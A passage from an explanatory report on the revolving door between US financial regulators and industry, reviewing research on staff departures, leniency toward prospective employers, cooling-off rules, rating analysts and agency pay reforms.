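- prompt corrective action directives, which restrict a bank according to how much capital it has
- terminations or suspensions of a bank's deposit insurance

They left out fines and bans, which mostly target individuals, and formal agreements, which agencies cannot enforce in federal court.

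Ten additional severe orders in a state and year were associated with increases of about 2.5 percentage points in the entry rate and 0.4 points in the exit rate, which averaged 3.5 percent. The results were similar when the economists compared states within the same year, which removes the effect of national booms and recessions. Exits rose when, under the quid pro quo view, they should have fallen, so the economists read the results as evidence against that view and for regulatory schooling.

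They also call the test "admittedly naïve". Orders measure enforcement, not the complexity of rules, and the totals do not show whether the people who left had pushed for the orders or resisted them. The totals also cannot rule out favours in individual cases, because a few examiners could trade leniency for jobs without visibly changing the overall flow.

Timing also weakens the case for schooling, which implies that people learn the rules first and leave later, because the test compares strictness with entries and exits in the same year. Hiring alone could explain some of the extra exits, since new recruits often leave. RegReport's *Report finds workplace environment in wake of sexual harassment charges, examiner attrition* (2024) puts turnover at 15.4 percent for FDIC examiners with two years of training, against 4.3 percent for other FDIC staff with two years of service. The skill-signalling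 view would also predict more exits in strict periods. The test is therefore decent evidence that leniency was not the usual way out of a regulator, but it does little to show which other explanation is right.

The three economists warned in *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a summary for the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, that restricting moves to industry without changing anything else could cost agencies talent. Seru gave the same warning on PBS. The warning does not depend on the schooling view being right.

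### Former regulators at the top of firms

Most people who leave a regulator never become senior executives, but those who do are easier to trace. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) checked whether executives at financial firms from 2001 to 2015 had worked at the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the SEC, the derivatives regulator (the Commodity Futures Trading Commission), or FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. The number of top executives per firm with such experience rose 24 percent over the period. Of the 994 listed financial firms in the study, 31 percent had at least one former regulator among their directors or senior executives.

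When a firm announced it was hiring a former regulator, its share price rose an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry. The rise was 0.8 percent if the person was joining the board or becoming one of the top three executives. Other changes among the top three executives brought no such gain. For a firm worth $10 billion, a 0.6 percent rise is $60 million, far more than most executives earn.

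The price rise shows that investors valued these hires, but they might have expected either expertise or favours. Shive and Forster think expertise is the better explanation, because firms became safer after the hire. In the next quarter, the part of share-price volatility specific to the firm fell by about 7.5 percent of its average. Firms also borrowed less relative to their size, in part by paying lower dividends. Most of these effects were stronger for people from the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which monitor firms' risks. The effects did not appear when the new executive came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. Fines and regulatory activity barely changed in the two years before and after the hire. However, the researchers could see only public actions, and they concluded only that any quid pro quo was "not flagrant".

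Former regulators may not have caused the fall in risk. Shive and Forster suggest that a firm under pressure from its regulator might take fewer risks and hire a former official as part of the same plan. They also found that former regulators earned a salary premium. The able recruit in the earlier example needed such a premium to make the agency job worthwhile, but an ordinary examiner who moves to a bank's compliance department may not get one.

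A newer and much broader study, Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), traced 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 US firms from 2000 to 2018. In an average year, 52 percent of firms had someone in a top position who had worked for one of 187 federal agencies, but only 18 percent had someone who had joined within two years of leaving an agency. The people who joined within two years did so a median of about five weeks after leaving.

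The Federal Reserve supplied recent leavers to more firms than any other agency except the Department of Defense. In an average year, 4.3 percent of firms had someone who had joined within two years of leaving the Fed, compared with 0.8 percent for the SEC and 0.5 percent for the FDIC. Some of these people may never have supervised a bank, because "committee member" was among the most common positions that recent leavers from all agencies had held. About 20 percent of finance and insurance firms had a recent leaver, compared with 35 percent of utilities.

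Emery and Faccio found that firms appointed more former regulators when an agency's rules for their industry became more restrictive, which suggests the firms wanted people who understood the rules. At S&P 500 companies, 7.7 percent of directors and executive officers had worked in government, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025).

A recession also seems to affect careers long after it ends. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) studied the heads of 50 federal agencies. Those who started work in a recession were more likely to begin in the public sector and, later, to move between government and industry. If the same is true of examiners, some of the people an agency recruits in a slump will leave when banks start hiring again. Agency heads also moved more often when the presidency changed party.

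### Departures in 2025 and 2026

Financial regulators lost staff quickly in 2025, mostly because the government was trying to shrink its workforce. Before the cuts, more than 41 percent of people leaving the FDIC were retiring, and about 25.5 percent were resigning to join banks or other private employers, according to exit surveys cited by the FDIC Office of Inspector General (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Bank Examiner Exits Risk Regulators’ SVB Fixes* (2023) described the Fed and the FDIC as struggling to hire examiners and keep experienced ones, and mentioned pay as a problem.

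In 2025 the government offered federal employees incentives to leave, including cash payments, early retirement and "deferred resignation", which at the SEC meant paid leave until the end of September. The SEC and FDIC figures separate people who took these offers from others who left.

| Agency | Period | Took an incentive to leave | Left otherwise | Size of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
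| SEC | Fiscal year 2025 | 599 | 272 | 871 departures, 18% of staff |
| FDIC | 2025 | 882 | 481 | About 20% of staff |
| OCC | Fiscal 2025 to 2026 (estimate) | No breakdown | No breakdown | 715 full-time-equivalent posts, 21% |
| Federal Reserve supervision division | By the end of 2026 (plan) | No breakdown | No breakdown | About 150 of 500 posts, 30% |

The SEC figures come from GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), and the FDIC figures from the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). At both agencies, about two-thirds of those who left took an incentive to leave. Departures without an incentive amounted to between 5 and 8 percent of staff, including retirements at the FDIC. RegReport put attrition among FDIC examiners at 6 percent in 2023, so these departures do not look unusually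 high.

If a quarter of the FDIC's 481 other leavers joined private employers, as in the earlier exit surveys, that would be about 120 people, or 9 percent of everyone who left. The figure could be higher, because some who took an incentive may also have had a better-paid job waiting. Someone with an offer from a bank had good reason to take months of paid leave first. Staff also had reasons to leave besides pay. The SEC ended routine telework in 2025, and 20 of the 61 employees GAO interviewed thought this would make it harder to keep or attract staff.

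The FDIC may not know why its employees left. In June 2025 it was still building a system to analyse exit surveys, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Succession Management and Employee Retention Efforts* (2025). The inspector general suspended its review of retention that month because the workforce was changing so quickly.

The OCC gives no reasons for its departures, but its budget includes what look like payments to people for leaving. Its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* shows $46 million in benefits for former personnel in 2025 and an estimated $34 million in 2026, falling to $0.3 million in 2027. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart* (2026) reported that the agency announced another round of buyouts in June 2026. The Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision division through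 attrition, retirements and incentives, according to a memo seen by Banking Dive.

The cuts also removed staff whom agencies don't usually struggle to keep. The FDIC had been losing examiners during or soon after training, but at the SEC, people with 20 years of service or more were especially likely to take the buyouts. More than half of the SEC employees GAO interviewed said that the people who left had specialist expertise or unique knowledge. Higher salaries might help an agency keep its trainees, but they would not have prevented most of the departures in 2025. The FDIC needs three years to train a replacement for an examiner who leaves.

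## Whether regulators go easy on firms that may hire them

To tell whether a particular examiner favoured a particular bank, researchers need to know what the examiner decided and where they worked afterwards. Counts of departures and enforcement orders, like those Lucca and colleagues used, can't show this. Bank examinations are mostly confidential, so much of the evidence is about people in similar jobs whose decisions are public, such as the SEC's lawyers and the analysts who rate bonds.

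### SEC lawyers and the firms that defend companies

Lawyers who leave the SEC often join law firms that defend companies against it. Four accounting researchers, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal, traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers and their part in 284 enforcement actions from 1990 to 2007, according to The New York Times. On average, harsher lawyers were more likely to get jobs at private law firms, according to Kempf's summary of the result. Trading leniency for jobs would have produced the opposite pattern. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012) reported that the prospect of a private job had made the lawyers step up their enforcement. But in the version they published in 2015, deHaan and colleagues also reported signs of leniency in parts of the sample.

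The average result is hard to interpret because law firms choose whom they hire. If they prefer aggressive litigators, the same pattern would appear even if no SEC lawyer ever thought about a future job. The study is therefore better evidence of what law firms look for in hiring than of what motivates SEC lawyers.

It also covers only cases that the SEC brought. The most valuable favour a lawyer could do for a company is to drop an investigation before anyone files a case, and a dropped investigation is not in the data. According to *Revolving Regulators*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the SEC's inspector general has identified cases involving the investment bank Bear Stearns and the Stanford Ponzi scheme in which the revolving door appeared to help hold off enforcement. POGO's Michael Smallberg told The New York Times that he did not dispute the researchers'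 findings but doubted that one study could track every way the revolving door might affect the SEC. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive, which still seems fair.

### State and federal examiners at the same bank

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of bank examiners comes from the United States, where a state-chartered bank has both a state and a federal supervisor. In many cases the two take turns examining the bank on a schedule they set in advance. The bank doesn't choose who comes next, so differences between consecutive examinations probably reflect the examiners more than the bank. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that federal examiners lowered banks' supervisory ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did.

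Agarwal and colleagues linked the leniency of state examiners mainly to concern for the local economy, and found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for a local bank. More regulators left in states where supervision was intense, according to a review of the research by Duchin and Wang, and lenient regulators had worse prospects of finding a job in finance, according to Kempf.

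The rotation is a very good way to measure how much stricter federal examiners are, but it doesn't show why they are stricter. To test the revolving door, the economists had to compare places with more and less intense supervision, and these may differ in other ways, including how many banks are hiring. The study also doesn't follow any examiner from a lenient report to a job at the bank that benefited.

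### Employees who turn down raises to keep their options open

Studies of people who have left government show who got a job, but not who was hoping for one. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) detects that hope in people still in government by using the salary threshold at which a stricter post-employment rule begins to apply.

All federal employees face some restrictions when they leave. Under the permanent bar described in the SEC's *Post-Employment Reference Guide* (2017), people who worked personally and substantially on an investigation or lawsuit may never contact the government on someone else's behalf to influence that matter. Senior employees also face a one-year ban on contacting their old agency about any matter, including those they never worked on. In 2021 this ban applied to anyone with basic pay of $172,400 or more. Former SEC lawyers who earned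 at least that much may not write to SEC staff or sit in meetings with them for a year after leaving, though they may advise colleagues who do. Those who earned slightly less can meet their old colleagues at once, except on matters where another ban applies.

The three economists used federal pay records from 2004 to 2021, about 22 million annual entries, to look for employees who had held their pay down to keep that freedom. For each agency, they counted the employees in each $1,000 salary band and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the threshold. The curve estimates how many people would be in each band if the threshold didn't matter. If employees are holding their pay down, there will be more people than estimated just below the threshold and fewer just above it.

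Suppose the curve predicts that 100 people will earn up to $6,000 above the threshold, but only 50 do. The other 50 have kept their pay from exceeding the threshold, and those most willing to do so have given up about $6,000 a year.

Of 166 agencies, 33 had a statistically significant cluster of salaries below the threshold, including the SEC, the FDIC and the OCC. Across those 33, employees on the margin gave up an average of $6,388 a year, and an average of 49.8 percent of employees responded to the threshold. When the economists repeated the analysis with a false threshold $20,000 lower, they found clusters at only two agencies. SEC staff were exempt from the one-year ban until April 2014, and their salaries clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

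The people in the clusters had received almost 30 percent more promotions than other employees with broadly similar pay, so they were not weak performers stuck at the top of a pay grade. They were also 5 percentage points more likely to leave government than comparable colleagues, and those who left were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists.

The 49.8 percent describes only employees whose pay would otherwise have put them just above the threshold, so Kalmenovitz and colleagues go too far in concluding that nearly half the employees at these agencies are actively considering private jobs. Only 4.3 percent of staff at the 33 agencies ever earned within $5,000 below the threshold. The estimates for single agencies are also very imprecise. At the FDIC, the estimated share who responded is 18.7 percent with a standard error of 47 percentage points, which is compatible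 with nobody or everybody responding. In an earlier draft that made different statistical choices, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found clusters at 13 agencies instead of 33 and put the average share at 32 percent. The evidence for clustering is convincing, especially at the SEC, but its size is not well established.

### Whether those employees were more lenient

To test whether wanting to keep a job option open leads regulators to do favours for potential employers, the economists studied about 600 SEC enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the threshold at some point between 2010 and 2017. The one-year ban that began in 2014 made private jobs less valuable to lawyers just above the threshold but not to those just below. If the hope of a job makes lawyers lenient, those above the threshold should have become stricter relative to the others.

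The economists report that lawyers just above the threshold became 35 percentage points more likely to file at least one enforcement action in a year than lawyers just below it in the same office and year. That difference is about as large as the average chance of filing one. The effect was strong for contested cases (31 points) and too small to distinguish from zero for settled cases (9 points). Contested cases take more work and make more enemies, so this fits the idea that the lawyers had less reason to be agreeable.

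But the lawyers above the threshold may not have become stricter. In the simplest version of the comparison, their chance of filing a case fell by about 2 percentage points after 2014, while it fell by 40 points among lawyers below the threshold. The effect comes almost entirely from this second fall, in a group that should not have changed because the ban did not affect its job prospects.

The makeup of the two groups also changed after the reform. The share of lawyers in the sample who were below the threshold rose from 64 percent before 2014 to 94 percent afterwards. Those who remained above it had shown that the ban didn't bother them, perhaps because they intended to spend their careers prosecuting fraud, and such people may always have filed more cases. The economists found no difference between the groups before 2014, but nobody had a reason to choose one side of the threshold over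 the other then. The test is still some of the best evidence that job prospects weaken enforcement, but it would be much stronger if it followed the same lawyers before and after the reform.

The economists also compared whole agencies and found that those with clusters had about 15 percent fewer paperwork rules in force than the rest. In the earlier draft, the difference was 51 percent. The comparison has no controls, and agencies differ in many ways, so it deserves little weight.

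Duchin and Wang found nearly the opposite pattern among agency heads. Agencies brought 53 percent more enforcement actions a year under leaders who had moved between government and business than under other leaders, after adjusting for permanent differences between agencies and for changes from year to year. Presidents may be more likely to choose such leaders when they want more enforcement, which could explain part of the difference. It may also matter that agency heads get public credit for large fines, while staff lawyers can quietly drop cases without public blame.

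### What cooling-off rules change

People can easily avoid a cooling-off rule that applies only above a certain salary. A 2007 law bars former congressional staff from lobbying their old employers for a year, but only if they earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street*, which examined congressional pay from 2001 to 2016, found that staff kept their salaries below that threshold. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, Cain and Drutman (2014) found that fewer of the staff subject to the law became lobbyists and that demand for exempt staff rose, apparently because lobbying firms hired them instead.

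The evidence from state governments is mixed too. Strickland (2020) found that longer cooling-off periods for state lawmakers did not significantly reduce the number who became lobbyists. Law and Long (2012) found that restricting the later jobs of commissioners who set electricity prices temporarily lowered prices for industrial customers but had no effect on prices for homes or shops. The restricted commissioners also served shorter terms and had trouble finding private work, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues take as a sign that the states were attracting weaker candidates. The economic models predicted this drawback, but the commissioners might also have had trouble finding work because the law restricted which jobs they could take.

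Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model to estimate what would happen if the federal rules changed. The results are averages for 32 agencies.

| Change in policy | Pay given up to stay below the threshold | Leniency | Supply of government staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban instead of one | Up 99% | Down 0.5% | Down 0.1% |
| No ban | Down 100% | Up 1.7% | Up 0.2% |
| Leniency twice as costly to the regulator | Down 50% | Down 50% | Down 4.1% |

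In the model, a longer ban reduces leniency by just 0.5 percent because only some employees respond to the prospect of a private job, and those who do can avoid the ban by staying below the threshold. That seems plausible, although the earlier draft put the reduction at 2.7 percent.

The economists also conclude that closer monitoring would work far better than a longer ban. Here the result comes mostly from an assumption. In their model, a regulator chooses an amount of leniency, l, to earn more in a later job. In simplified form, each extra unit of leniency brings a roughly constant benefit B, while the expected cost of getting caught is:

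cost = ½ × γ × l²

The regulator stops when one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

γ × l = B, so l = B ÷ γ

Doubling the cost parameter γ therefore halves leniency, whatever the pay records contain. The model also doesn't explain how an agency could double γ. The agency's managers would first have to recognise leniency, and Kempf points out that nobody knows how harsh most regulators should be.

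Most cooling-off rules apply to people leaving government, but old loyalties can also affect people entering it. The accounting professors Kubic and Toynbee found that SEC staff who review companies' financial statements were less likely to flag errors at companies audited by the reviewers' former firms, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. The reviewers may have trusted methods they had once used, or liked the people, without wanting their old jobs back. The researchers suggest a cooling-off period for new recruits. In another McCombs article, *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, they argue that the usual one or two years may be too short for professional loyalties to fade.

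### Two studies of rating analysts

Borrowers usually pay credit-rating agencies to rate their debt, and the agencies' analysts often leave for firms they rated. The analysts' work is unusually easy to check because ratings are public, several agencies often rate the same debt, and later events show which ratings were too generous.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. It compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, before and during the period leading up to the move. Suppose two agencies give a company the same rating. If an analyst at one agency raises that rating by one notch, the smallest step on the scale, in the year before joining the company, and the other agency leaves its rating unchanged, the analyst's rating is estimated to be inflated by one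 notch.

By this measure, analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs. They did not inflate the ratings of other companies they covered, so they had not simply become more generous. Market-based measures of credit quality suggest that the future employers' ratings also became less informative, which favours bias as the explanation. If the analysts had raised a company's rating and joined it because they knew something good about it, their ratings should have become more informative.

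Kempf studied a different group, analysts at the rating agency Moody's. She linked the careers of 245 analysts to 24,406 ratings they gave to securitised debt between 2000 and 2009, according to her summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Securitised debt bundles loans, such as mortgages, into securities. About 27 percent of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank.

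Kempf measured an analyst's error as the number of notches between the original rating and the rating three years later. A separate team at Moody's made the later adjustments, so analysts could not hide their own mistakes. She compared analysts who had rated the same kind of security in the same half-year. Those who were one standard deviation more accurate were 5.5 percentage points more likely to join a top bank by the end of the next half-year; the average chance was about 7 percent.

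Good analysts might get good jobs without trying harder, so Kempf also looked for changes in effort. In an earlier draft, she identified 18 occasions when a new investment bank started selling a type of security, which created more potential jobs for the analysts who rated it. Their ratings improved by about one notch relative to those of analysts covering other products. The improvement was concentrated among analysts whose age and education made a move to banking likely, which is hard to explain unless they were working harder to get hired. The published version also uses the departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year. Its estimates imply that accuracy improves by 38 to 44 percent when the chance of a bank job rises by one standard deviation.

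Kempf compared analysts at one agency with each other, so her comparison could not detect any pressure that made all of them too generous. The average rating in her sample moved by 2.69 notches within three years, and over-generous ratings of securities like these helped cause the 2008 crisis. The analysts who joined banks did better than their colleagues, but their colleagues may not have done well.

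### How both findings can be true

Cornaggia and colleagues studied analysts who joined companies they had rated. In Kempf's sample, by contrast, only 14 of the 66 analysts who moved to a top bank had rated that bank's securities during their last year at Moody's. The other 52 had little recent opportunity to do their future employer a favour, and any bank could notice their accuracy.

Optimism did improve analysts' chances of being hired by a bank soon after rating its securities, but only about a quarter as much as accuracy did. According to ProMarket's account of an early draft, analysts also became less accurate on their future employers' securities during their last year at Moody's.

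The same analyst can fit both patterns. An analyst might, for example, rate 20 securities in a year, two of them for a bank that is about to offer the analyst a job. If the ratings are off by 2 notches on the other 18 and, out of generosity, by 4 notches on those two, the average error is (18 × 2 + 2 × 4) ÷ 20 = 2.2 notches, better than the sample average of 2.69. A study of all 20 ratings would therefore find the analyst more accurate than average, while the bias would show up in a study that looked only at ratings for the future employer.

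Kempf infers from this that the incentive to be accurate outweighs the incentive to inflate ratings. That is probably right for the average quality of ratings, but the average matters less to an investor who bought the two inflated securities. In supervision, the few biased decisions could be the ones about the largest banks.

### When a job prospect softens a decision

Kempf notes that the wider literature divides along the same line. Researchers who look at all moves into industry tend to find that strict or skilled people get the jobs, as with the SEC lawyers, while those who look at moves to a firm the person has dealt with tend to find favours to that firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann, as described by Duchin and Wang, found that US patent examiners grant more patents to the firms that later hire them, and that other inventors cite those patents less. A firm under review gains directly from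 a soft decision, whereas a rival, or a law firm looking for a good litigator, gains nothing from it and has more use for someone competent.

However, employers can reward skill only if they can see it. Anyone can read a bond rating or a complaint the SEC has filed in court, but a bank examiner's report normally goes only to the agency and the bank. The employer best placed to judge the examiner's work is therefore also the one that would benefit most from leniency. That bank may still want a tough examiner to help it prepare for the next inspection, but it knows every concession the examiner made, while other banks must rely on gossip and references. So the encouraging results for rating analysts may not apply well to supervisors who work in private.

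A favour is also worth more when one person can deliver it. At Moody's, the lead analyst meets the client and proposes a rating, but a committee decides. Individual analysts still have some influence. Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2016), whom Kempf cites, attribute 30 percent of the variation in ratings of the same company's bonds to individual analysts. Rotation between state and federal examiners should further reduce the value of a favour, since a different agency will look at the same loans next time. An examiner-in-charge who spends years at one large bank has more to offer, particularly if nobody outside the team reviews the hardest judgements.

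Leniency is therefore most likely when someone reviews a single firm for a long time, in private and with little second-guessing, and that firm is also their most likely next employer. A restriction can target that situation without ruling out every industry job. Kempf suggests barring analysts only from joining firms they have recently rated. If "recently" meant within the last year, this would have blocked 14 of the 66 moves to top banks in her sample. The other 52 analysts would have kept their incentive to be accurate. The same rule would be harder on an examiner with specialist knowledge that only a few very large banks need, because it might rule out one of only three or four possible employers.

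## What happened when regulators' pay was changed

Restrictions on later jobs discourage regulators from leaving. Governments have also tried to keep them by raising salaries or tying raises to performance. One of the best-documented attempts began at the SEC in 2002, after Congress let the agency match the bank regulators' pay.

### The SEC's pay rise of 2002

More than 1,000 employees, about a third of the staff, left the SEC from 1998 to 2000. GAO reported that turnover among the agency's attorneys, accountants and examiners averaged 15 percent in 2000, more than twice the rate for comparable government jobs, though it later testified that the figure was almost twice that rate. SEC officials blamed pay, telling GAO that staff often earned 50 percent less than people in similar private jobs, and 18 to 39 percent less than their counterparts at other financial regulators.

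In 2001 GAO surveyed 1,380 current and 336 former attorneys, accountants and examiners. Pay was the most common reason for leaving or considering leaving, cited by 70 percent of current staff and 78 percent of former staff. It mattered more to attorneys than to accountants or examiners. Many people also mentioned unpaid overtime, poor administrative support and a lack of promotions, though promotions are hard to separate from pay. Fifty-six percent of former staff said they had been dissatisfied with their total pay, compared with 64 percent of current staff, so a good offer may draw away people who were not especially unhappy with their salary.

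In March 2002, the SEC sent Congress a plan, *Pay Parity Implementation*, to raise base pay by about 6 percent. Changes to local supplements would bring the minimum raise to about 8 percent in Washington and 11 percent in New York, and experienced attorneys, accountants and examiners could get more. Supervisors would earn about 6 percent more than other staff at the same grade, because becoming a manager had often meant more responsibility for the same pay. Raises would depend on merit instead of length of service.

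The SEC expected the new pay to cost $76 million in 2003, or about $25,000 for each of its roughly 3,000 employees, so many of them were probably due much more than the minimum. Private firms were offering departing senior attorneys $185,000 to $250,000, and the SEC aimed for the lower end even of regulators' pay. Before the change, a second-year attorney could earn at most $72,000 at the SEC and $97,800 at the FDIC.

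The SEC's turnover fell from 8 percent in fiscal 2001 to 1.5 percent in fiscal 2003, according to its chairman, William Donaldson, who gave the raises some of the credit (Government Executive, *Chairman says filling vacant SEC jobs has been difficult*, 2004). But the decline began before the raises. The SEC's figures show turnover falling from 13.8 percent in 2000 to 8.5 percent in 2001, while the government-wide rate fell only from 6.8 to 6.4 percent. The agency thought that special pay rates it introduced in March 2001 had helped, but half the fiscal year was over by then. The end of the technology boom probably also reduced turnover. Lucca and colleagues found that fewer regulators leave in recessions, so turnover could fall after a raise given during a downturn even if the raise had no effect.

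An earlier raise at the SEC shows how quickly the benefit can fade. In 1992 the agency began paying experienced attorneys and accountants about 10 percent above base pay. The agency says this eased its staffing problems for a while. From 1994 other federal employees received growing supplements for local labour costs. Staff on the special rates were not eligible for these, so their advantage gradually disappeared.

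The SEC still had trouble hiring after 2002. After a series of corporate scandals, Congress increased the agency's funding by 45 percent for 2003, mostly to pay for 842 new posts. The SEC could not fill hundreds of them and gave back $103 million, according to Government Executive's *SEC to return part of its 2003 appropriations* (2003). Congress had passed the budget five months late and had been slow to make accountants easier to hire, but SEC chairman William Donaldson also said that private accounting jobs in Washington still paid substantially more.

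### What the follow-up survey could not measure

GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004) repeated most of the questions from an earlier survey and received 388 usable replies from a sample of 531. Employees were significantly more satisfied than before with their pay, flexible hours and ability to work from home. They were still satisfied with their jobs overall and found the work meaningful. However, they were less happy with their immediate supervisors and with management's guidance. They were also more dissatisfied with the appraisal system, which they thought applied standards inconsistently and did little to motivate good work. The SEC had introduced a new appraisal system the year before.

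GAO excluded everyone hired in the previous three years, 648 people out of about 2,300, so that it could compare similar groups. The survey therefore can't show whether better pay brought in better recruits. People who were unhappy with their pay in 2001 may also have left by 2004, which would have raised average satisfaction even without a raise. GAO also dropped its questions about why people leave, so it could not check whether pay had become a less common reason.

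Job satisfaction is also a poor measure of oversight. Examiners might enjoy their work because they never argue with the firms they inspect, and SEC staff were content with their jobs during years when the agency was failing to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud. A survey meant to measure oversight would have to cover the problems staff had found or missed.

Turnover gives a more plausible link between pay and oversight. GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) found that high turnover had left the agency with less experienced staff, which contributed to delays in its reviews. By the SEC's estimate, a new employee works at no more than half of full productivity after one year and at 80 percent after two. If productivity rises steadily, a new employee averages 25 percent in the first year and 65 percent in the second, so each departure costs:

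(1 − 0.25) + (1 − 0.65) = 1.1 years of experienced work

An agency with 1,000 staff that cut turnover from 14 to 7 percent would have 70 fewer departures a year and save about 77 years of work, not counting the time colleagues spend on training. The staff wouldn't necessarily use the extra time well.

### Salaries chosen by lottery in Mexico

The whole SEC moved to the new pay scale together, so researchers cannot separate the effect of higher pay from that of a weaker job market. They could isolate the effect of pay in a 2011 recruitment drive by the Mexican government, because a lottery decided what salary each recruitment site advertised. The government wanted to hire about 350 people to work on community development in some of the country's poorest municipalities, and each site offered either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month for the same job.

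In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) found that applicants at the higher-paying sites did better on an intelligence test and had earned more in their previous jobs than those at the lower-paying sites. These applicants were also at least as interested in public service, which counts against the worry that higher pay attracts people who only want money. People offered a job were more likely to accept it at the higher salary. The economists estimated that a 1 percent rise in pay increased the supply of willing workers by about 2 percent.

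The experiment is much better evidence about the level of pay than anything from the SEC, but it measured only recruitment, not whether the better-paid employees did better work or stayed longer. Bond and Glode's objection still applies, since the higher salary cost a third more per person and the more capable recruits might not have been a third more productive.

The result probably applies best to trainee examiners, whose other job offers may be only somewhat better than the agency's, so a raise of a third can persuade them to choose the agency. For an experienced attorney on $100,000 with a private offer of $185,000, the same raise would still leave a gap of $52,000. The applicants in Mexico were also not choosing between a ministry and a bank that could raise its offer in response.

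### Performance pay at nine agencies

Other reforms changed how agencies decided raises more than they changed average pay. Under performance pay, an employee's raise depends on a rating instead of length of service. The OCC adopted performance pay in 1981. Its managers put staff into four categories each year, and only those in the top two could receive merit raises.

Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2025), in *Escaping Pay-for-Performance*, studied nine US agencies with financial duties that made the change between 1981 and 2006, including the OCC, the OTS, the SEC and the FDIC. They used payroll records for about 30,000 employees, covering three years before and three years after each reform. For comparison, they used mainly agencies that had not yet switched. In simplified form, their estimate is:

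effect = change in exit rate at the reforming agency − change in exit rate at the other agencies

The SEC's falling turnover after 2002 does not contradict the study. If exits fell from 8 to 7 percent at the reforming agency and from 8 to 4 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect would be an increase of 3 percentage points. The study's estimate is also an average across all nine reforms.

Performance pay increased exits by 43 to 57 percent relative to the average, depending on which other factors were controlled for. In the simplest analysis, the increase was 3.4 percentage points, compared with normal turnover of about 8 percent a year. People below retirement age accounted for about 94 percent of that increase. Exits peaked within two years and then declined, so some of the effect may have been a single wave of departures by people who disliked the new system. A three-year window is too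 short to show whether exits stayed higher.

The FDIC is a weak point in the study. Chen and colleagues date its reform to 2003, but GAO wrote in 2007 that the agency had been linking pay to performance since 1998. GAO also noted that the FDIC had paid people to leave as it shrank, during part of the period from 1990 to 2006. If some of those buyouts followed the 2003 reform, the comparison would count them as an effect of performance pay. But the buyouts cannot explain the whole result, because in a separate test that excluded the FDIC, exits still rose at agencies where many employees found the appraisal standards unclear.

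Output increased too. The economists counted the proposed and final rules that 724 regulators helped to write. After the switch to performance pay, these regulators became 62 to 68 percent more likely to work on a new rule in a given year. The total number of documents per person rose by about 75 percent.

These figures come from only three reforms, at the SEC, the FDIC and the derivatives regulator, because the government did not publish the names of rule-writers in a usable form before 2000. The SEC's reform came in the same year as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which ordered the agency to write many new rules after the Enron scandal, so SEC lawyers would have written more rules in those years under any pay system. A higher count of rules also does not necessarily mean better rules, and the count leaves out the inspections that make up most of an examiner's job.

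### Who left and who stayed

Chen and colleagues think performance pay led people to leave for two reasons. It made them work harder, which gave them more skills and a better record to show private employers. It also made government work less appealing, because pay became less certain and many people distrusted the ratings.

An invented example shows how the two combine. A regulator earns 100, values public service as much as another 40 in pay, and could earn 130 at a bank. Staying is worth 140, so the regulator stays. Under performance pay, the salary is equally likely to be 90 or 110, which the regulator, who dislikes risk, values the same as a certain 97. Distrust of the ratings lowers the value of public service to the regulator from 40 to 35, and a stronger record raises the bank's offer to 140. Staying is now worth 132, so the regulator leaves. A colleague who had valued public service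 at 60 would stay, because staying would still be worth 152.

The payroll data fit the claim that pay became riskier. Average pay showed no statistically significant change, but the spread of salaries, measured by the standard deviation, grew by 26 percent. The chance of a large pay cut increased by between 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. The economists defined a large cut as a fall of at least 2.95 percent after inflation, so someone who got no raise in a year of 4 percent inflation would count.

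The study also used career data from online profiles to follow 904 people after they left government. They had earned an average of about $135,000 there, in 2023 dollars. Their first private job paid over $205,000, or nearly $300,000 with bonuses. More than 40 percent started as directors or higher, but almost a third took junior or associate positions. Those who left after a reform started on base salaries 53 percent higher, relative to people who left the comparison agencies. The data provider estimates salaries from job title, employer and location, so this difference means that they got jobs that usually pay more. The difference could reflect harder work at the agency or a change in who chose to leave.

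The people who left took private jobs with riskier pay, which fits poorly with the idea that they left because they wanted a steady income. The economists accept that dislike of risk cannot be the whole explanation. Their comparisons between groups of employees give more support to two other explanations, distrust of the ratings and weak attachment to public service.

| Group | Rise in exits (percentage points) | Comparison group | Rise in exits (percentage points) |
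|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with unclear appraisal standards | 3.8 | Agency with clear standards | None detected |
| Few colleagues in the same job and office | 4.1 | Many such colleagues | 2.6 |
| Paid less than expected before the reform | 3.9 | Paid more than expected | 1.5 |
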